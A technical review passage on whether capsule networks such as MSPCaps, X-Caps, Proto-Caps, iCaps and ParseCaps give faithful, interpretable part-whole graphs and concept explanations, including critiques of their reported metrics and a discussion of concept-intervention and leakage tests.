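MSPCaps (Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the routing loop with a single comparison between capsules at different scales. The network divides its feature maps of 32 by 32, 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 positions into patches of 4 by 4. Each patch becomes one capsule, which gives 64 fine, 16 medium and 4 coarse capsules. Routing combines the fine capsules with the medium ones, then combines the result with the coarse ones.

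In the first step, each medium capsule k covers the same area as four fine capsules. Both kinds cast votes for every higher capsule j, and the coefficient is

cⱼₖ = softmax(maxₘ (ûᶠⱼₘₖ · ûᶜⱼₖ / √d))

where ûᶠ is a vote from the finer scale, ûᶜ is a vote from the coarser scale, m runs over the finer capsules in the group, and d is the number of dimensions in a vote. The higher capsule's output is the squashed sum of cⱼₖ ûᶜⱼₖ.

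Taking the maximum makes these links hard to read as part-whole relations. A group scores 2.0 if one fine capsule has an agreement of 2.0 with its coarser partner and the other three have almost none, but only 1.9 if all four have an agreement of 1.9. The coefficient measures the best match in a group and ignores how many parts agree. Only the coarser votes enter the sum, so the fine capsule with the highest agreement affects how much its partner's vote counts but adds none of its own vote to the output.

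Hu and colleagues state that only the most coherent capsules contribute to the final vote, but this selection applies only to the finer capsules, because a softmax gives every coarser capsule some weight. The final graph is small, with 40 links between four coarse capsules and ten classes. Each coarse capsule summarises a quarter of the last feature map, so even a faithful graph could show little more than which quarter of the image supported the prediction.

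The smaller version of MSPCaps scored 88.7% on CIFAR-10 with the new routing and 87.5% with dynamic routing. The larger version scored 92.9% and 92.6%. The versions with dynamic routing also had more weights and a different arrangement of routing blocks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the links. Hu and colleagues also trained the smaller version on the coarsest feature map alone, and it still reached 87.5%, so agreement across scales can account for little more than a percentage point of its accuracy.

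On most of the image sets, Hu and colleagues randomly dropped 10% of the coupling coefficients during training, a common way to prevent overfitting. This trains the network to give the right answer when some links are missing, which helps accuracy but may make any single link matter less. It is therefore especially important to test whether the output depends on the links. Hu and colleagues measured accuracy, size and resistance to adversarial attacks, but did not test an explanation or compare the new links with uniform ones.

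*ParseCaps* (2024), a capsule network for medical images, also uses sparse links, but its case for interpretability relies mainly on matching the numbers inside its capsules to concepts that clinicians understand.

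## Capsules trained to match named concepts

A sparser graph is easier to read only if people can tell what its nodes represent. In capsule networks that learn only to classify and reconstruct images, a single number in a capsule often mixes several properties. Some researchers therefore choose concepts that people already use, such as "sharp margin", and penalise the network during training when a capsule, or one number inside it, does not match its concept.

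### Radiologists' attributes in X-Caps

Radiologists judge whether a lung nodule is malignant partly by features they can name, such as how round it is or whether spikes stick out from its edge (spiculation). They scored these features from 1 to 5 for a public collection of about 1,000 chest scans. LaLonde, Torigian and Bagci used the scores for six features to train X-Caps, the network in *Encoding Visual Attributes in Capsules for Explainable Medical Diagnoses*. Its lower layers follow the 2017 design, but its top capsule layer has six attribute capsules of sixteen numbers each. The length of each capsule gives the score for its attribute, and training penalises any difference from the radiologists' average score. A final layer predicts malignancy from the attribute capsules.

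A digit can't be both a 3 and a 5, but a nodule can be both lobulated and spiculated. With the usual softmax, these attributes would compete for each part's weight, so X-Caps computes every link separately:

rᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / (1 + exp(bᵢⱼ))

If a part has a score of 2 for two attributes and −2 for the other four, it gets a link of 0.88 to each of the first two. A softmax would give each a link of 0.48. Using the softmax instead reduced the accuracy of malignancy predictions from 86.4% to 80.7%.

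It also changes what the graph means. The weights leaving a part no longer sum to 1, and the parts now link to attributes of a nodule, such as roundness, rather than to wholes that contain them. The graph can show which parts provide evidence for an attribute, but it isn't a parse tree. Parts that the network barely detects are even more misleading than before. The routing scores start at 1, which gives every link an initial weight of 0.73, and these parts keep weights of about 0.73 to all six attributes.

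LaLonde and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it is within one point of the radiologists' average. Accuracy ranged from 71% for lobulation to 93% for texture. For malignancy, it was well above the 77.0% achieved by an adapted 2017 network. The criterion is lenient, since a model that always answered 3 would be correct whenever the average was between 2 and 4.

They also write that the malignancy prediction comes solely from interpretable features. But the final layer receives all sixteen numbers in each capsule, while the radiologists' scores constrain only the capsule's length. Suppose a spiculation capsule has two numbers, and the final layer gives them weights of 1 and −1. The capsules (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) both have length 0.6, so a radiologist would see the same spiculation score for both, but the first adds 0.6 to the malignancy score and the second subtracts 0.6. The capsule's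 direction could therefore carry information about malignancy that is unrelated to spiculation.

### What the labels add

Gallée, Beer and Götz (2023), in *Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information*, extended this approach to eight attributes. Their network, Proto-Caps, stores typical examples from the training images, called prototypes, for each attribute. To classify a nodule, it finds the prototype closest to each attribute capsule and predicts malignancy from those prototypes. A radiologist can then compare the nodule with the stored example of an attribute such as spiculation and judge whether the match is reasonable.

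Proto-Caps predicted malignancy with 93.0% accuracy when every training nodule had attribute labels, and with 92.4% accuracy when a tenth of the nodules or none had them. Without any attribute labels, however, people could no longer tell what the capsules stood for. Since the network can classify nodules about as well without these labels, it might not rely on the named attributes even when it predicts them correctly.

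Gallée and colleagues tested whether errors in the attributes could predict errors in malignancy, and report an accuracy of 93%. But if the network is right about malignancy 93% of the time, always guessing that it is right would be just as accurate.

In a follow-up study, *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), Gallée, Lisson and colleagues showed six radiologists 36 nodules, half of which Proto-Caps had misclassified. Most of the radiologists found the attribute scores helpful. Scores and prototypes together improved their diagnoses when the network was right but worsened them when it was wrong. The radiologists' confidence in the network also tended to rise when it was wrong. The study was small and the radiologists saw only a flat image of each nodule, but it illustrates the danger of explanations that are plausible whether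 or not they are faithful.

### Concepts named after training

Concept labels are expensive, and Jung, Lee and colleagues (2020) tried to do without them in *iCaps*. Their network describes an image in two parts. The class capsule, with four numbers for digits and eight for faces, is meant to hold everything relevant to the class, and a separate residual vector the rest, such as stroke thickness or background colour.

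To enforce this, the network generates images from the class capsule of one image and the residual of another. Combining the class capsule of a 3 with the residual of a thick, slanted 7 should produce a thick, slanted 3. A second classifier must recognise this image as confidently as a 3 generated with its own residual. Another part of the network receives two generated images that differ in only one number of the class capsule, and must identify that number. This makes the network less likely to encode the same concept in two numbers.

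The separation largely kept class information out of the residuals. When Jung and colleagues trained a new classifier on the residuals alone, it scored 9.9% on MNIST and SVHN and 50.1% on CelebA, which is no better than guessing. This doesn't show that the class capsules are free of irrelevant information. Jung and colleagues also state that interpretability did not reduce accuracy, but on SVHN iCaps scored 92.0%, compared with 97.1% for DeepCaps, the network it builds on. On CelebA iCaps did slightly better, with 98.4% against 97.4%.

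Jung and colleagues named the concepts afterwards by looking at images with high and low values. For the classes male and female, they identified age, hair length, makeup, skin tone, men's fringes, clothes, beards and smiling. Some of these reflect imbalances in the data. Smiling women outnumber smiling men two to one in CelebA, and the network had learned to treat a smile as a sign of a woman. Finding such a bias is useful, and nobody had to think of smiling in advance.

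The concept names are less certain than those in X-Caps because no labels support them. Jung, Lee and colleagues report in *Supplementary material for iCaps* that three training runs produced broadly the same concepts, but that doubling the size of the class capsule made the concepts hard to recognise. Some of the photographs with the most extreme beard values showed people without beards, although the network's reconstructions of these photographs seemed to show beards.

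The confidence of iCaps is the length of its class capsule, so the contribution of each number in the capsule can be measured by its share of the squared length. In the published values for one correctly classified woman, smiling contributed 27%, skin tone 22%, makeup 13% and hair length 7%. Jung and colleagues explain this prediction by her long hair, pale skin, smile and lack of a beard or men's fringe. They leave out makeup, which contributed almost twice as much as hair length.

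### How ParseCaps builds its tree

*ParseCaps* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2025) aims to improve both the links in the part-whole graph and the meaning of its nodes. Its parse convolutional capsule layers arrange the capsules in a square grid and slide a 3 by 3 window over it two steps at a time, so each layer outputs about a quarter as many capsules as it receives, with more numbers in each. For brain scans, the network starts with 784 capsules of 8 numbers, then has 196 of 16, 49 of 36, 13 of 64 and finally a single capsule of 64. In OrthCaps, an earlier network from the same group, the number of capsules by contrast rises from 16 to 128 before the last layer.

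This gives the network a tree-like shape, with many small parts at the bottom and a few large wholes at the top. The shape is the same for every image, so it doesn't show that any part is assigned to the right whole.

The links come from sparse axial attention routing, which needs no iterations. The convolution makes a first prediction Û of the higher capsules, and the network compares it with K, a transformed version of the lower capsules:

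C = α-entmax(Û Kᵀ / √d)

where d is the number of dimensions in a higher capsule. The function α-entmax works like a softmax but can set weak links to exactly zero. For scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, a softmax gives weights of 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. The standard α-entmax with α = 2 gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The zeros come from the routing calculation itself, so no entropy penalty or pruning is necessary.

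Geng and colleagues describe this as lower capsules choosing their most relevant parents. But if the function normalises over the lower capsules, as attention usually does, a part could link strongly to several parents or to none. They acknowledge that the result is not a strict parse tree, because forcing every part to have one parent lost too many features and caused overfitting.

A second branch, axial attention, applies the same kind of calculation to the individual numbers inside the capsules, since some may matter more than others. The network adds the outputs of the two branches to get the higher capsules, so a graph drawn only from the links in C would leave out the axial branch's contribution.

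### A number for each concept

At the top, ParseCaps splits into two layers. One produces class capsules, which make the prediction. The other produces a concept capsule for each named concept and reduces each concept capsule to a single number. Together, these numbers form the global capsule. For skin images, the global capsule has seven numbers, one each for typical pigment network, atypical pigment network, blue-whitish veil, regular streaks, irregular streaks, regular dots, and irregular dots.

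When concept labels are available, training adds two losses to the usual classification loss. The presentation loss, Lₚ, applies the margin loss of 2017 to the concept capsules, except that it gives present and absent concepts equal weight. The triplet loss, Lₜ, places capsules and the phrases for their concepts in a shared space. According to the description in words, each phrase should be closer to its own capsule than to any other by a margin t, which corresponds to

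Lₜ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(0, ‖ũᵢ − p̃ᵢ‖² − ‖ũⱼ − p̃ᵢ‖² + t)

where ũ and p̃ are the positions of capsules and phrases. The preprint of *ParseCaps* prints the two distances in the opposite order, which would reward the wrong matches and is presumably a misprint. The total loss is the classification loss plus 0.5 Lₚ and 0.1 Lₜ.

Without concept labels, the network has to reconstruct the image from the global capsule. This encourages the capsule to retain information about the image but doesn't assign a concept to each of its numbers. Geng and colleagues tried this approach on a small subset of ImageNet and named eight numbers by looking at the images that activated them most. The names included vertical lines, green things, an animal's face and a left-facing bird with a pointed beak, although slippers also activated the bird number.

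### Results on brain scans and skin images

ParseCaps classified 99.4% of the test images correctly on CE-MRI, a set of 3,064 brain scans with three types of tumour. DeepCaps scored 93.7% and the 2017 design 92.2%. The scans come from 233 patients, about 13 images each, and the paper doesn't state whether all of a patient's images went into the same split. If they didn't, the network may have been tested on scans very similar to ones it was trained on. The paper describes no concept labels for these scans, so the result is not evidence about the network's explanations.

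The skin images do have concept labels. ParseCaps scored 97.5% on PH2, compared with 96.0% for the best alternative, but PH2 has only 200 images. A test set of a tenth of them has 20 images, so each image changes the score by five percentage points. On Derm7pt, with about 2,000 images, ParseCaps scored 83.4% and the best alternative 84.3%. On the two sets combined, ParseCaps scored 88.0% and the best alternative 84.4%.

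Geng and colleagues measured how far the predicted concepts were from the labels only on PH2.

| Losses used in training | Accuracy (%) | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 94.9 | 4.02 |
| Classification and presentation | 95.0 | 3.93 |
| Classification and triplet | 97.3 | 1.13 |
| All three | 97.5 | 0.98 |

The triplet loss accounts for almost all of the improvement. The paper's text understates its effect because it mislabels the results without the presentation loss as the results without the triplet loss.

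The error is hard to interpret. The paper calls it an L2 distance, but seven values between 0 and 1 can't be further than √7, or about 2.65, from their targets, so 4.02 must be on some other scale. If it is a squared distance, an error of 0.98 is about what a model would get if it had one of the seven concepts completely wrong on every image.

Geng and colleagues otherwise judged the explanations by eye. Heatmaps for the concept capsules coincided with the skin lesions, while those from a version without the tree-like structure highlighted edges. This is a weak test of the concepts. Irregular streaks and irregular dots both occur inside the lesion, so a heatmap covering the lesion would look right for either.

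### Changing a concept and observing the class

Even a perfectly predicted concept may play no part in the class decision. Researchers can test whether it does by intervening on the concept.

1. Run the network on an image and record its concept values and its class.
2. Change one concept value, leaving the image and the other concepts as they are.
3. Recompute the layers above the concepts and see whether the class changes as expected.

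Raising a nodule's spiculation score from 1 to 5, for example, should make the network predict higher malignancy. If the prediction doesn't change for any nodule, the spiculation score does not explain it.

This test is common for concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then compute the class from them. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests both correcting a concept, which should improve the prediction, and corrupting it, which should worsen it. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds one concept typical of the correct class to an image's text description. This raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong. The classifier responds to the concepts, but each added concept was chosen using the correct class, so it also strongly indicates the answer.

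A class can also depend on a concept's value for reasons unrelated to the concept's meaning. Concept values of 0.01 and 0.04 both mean "absent" to a reader, but the class layer may use the difference between them as information about the class. Researchers call this leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a network that classified digits as odd or even with high accuracy from two concepts that revealed little about parity. Replacing the predicted concept values with the true labels exposes leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats a drop in accuracy after this replacement as a sign that the class layer relies on something other than the concepts' meaning.

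Leakage is a particular concern for medical attributes because six attributes are unlikely to cover everything in a scan that bears on malignancy. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) found more leakage in 14 of 15 model types when the set of concepts was incomplete.

None of the papers on X-Caps, Proto-Caps, iCaps and ParseCaps reports changing a single concept inside the network and checking whether the predicted class changes. LaLonde and colleagues varied the numbers in X-Caps's attribute capsules, but only to see how the reconstructed nodule changed. They could have replaced one nodule's spiculation capsule with the capsule from another nodule that had the same spiculation score. If the malignancy prediction changed, the prediction would depend on something in the capsule besides the score. Researchers could make the same kind of swap with prototypes in Proto-Caps.

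Jung and colleagues swapped whole class capsules in iCaps, but they judged the generated images by eye and did not isolate any one concept. The network's design also limits what an intervention could show. For the woman in the earlier example, the beard number is 0.41, which means no beard. Setting it to 0 would lower the confidence from nearly 1.00 to 0.91. Setting it to −0.41, which means a beard, would restore the confidence completely. The length of a capsule does not depend on the signs of its numbers, so a beard would count as much in favour of "female" as the lack of one.

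In ParseCaps, as Geng and colleagues describe it, the class capsules and concept capsules are on separate branches, so changing a number in the global capsule can't change the class. The concept labels may improve the layers that both branches share, but the model predicts the concepts alongside the diagnosis and doesn't use them to reach it.

The closest published test changes the image instead. *FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used artificial nodules with known attributes and a known rule for the class. The researchers varied one attribute at a time, kept everything else fixed, and compared the change in each model's prediction with the change the rule required. Proto-Caps, one of the five models tested, almost always predicted both the class and the attributes to within one point of the truth when trained on 1,800 images.

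The models followed most of the rules well but had trouble with roundness. Under the rules, an oval shape raised the class score and a round shape lowered it in nodules without internal structure, and the effects were reversed in nodules with internal structure. The models learned this relationship only for nodules without internal structure. Their nearly perfect scores for concepts and classes did not reveal this mistake in how they connected the two. Even a model that passed this test might not use its named concepts, because a change to the image can affect the class through any information in the capsules.
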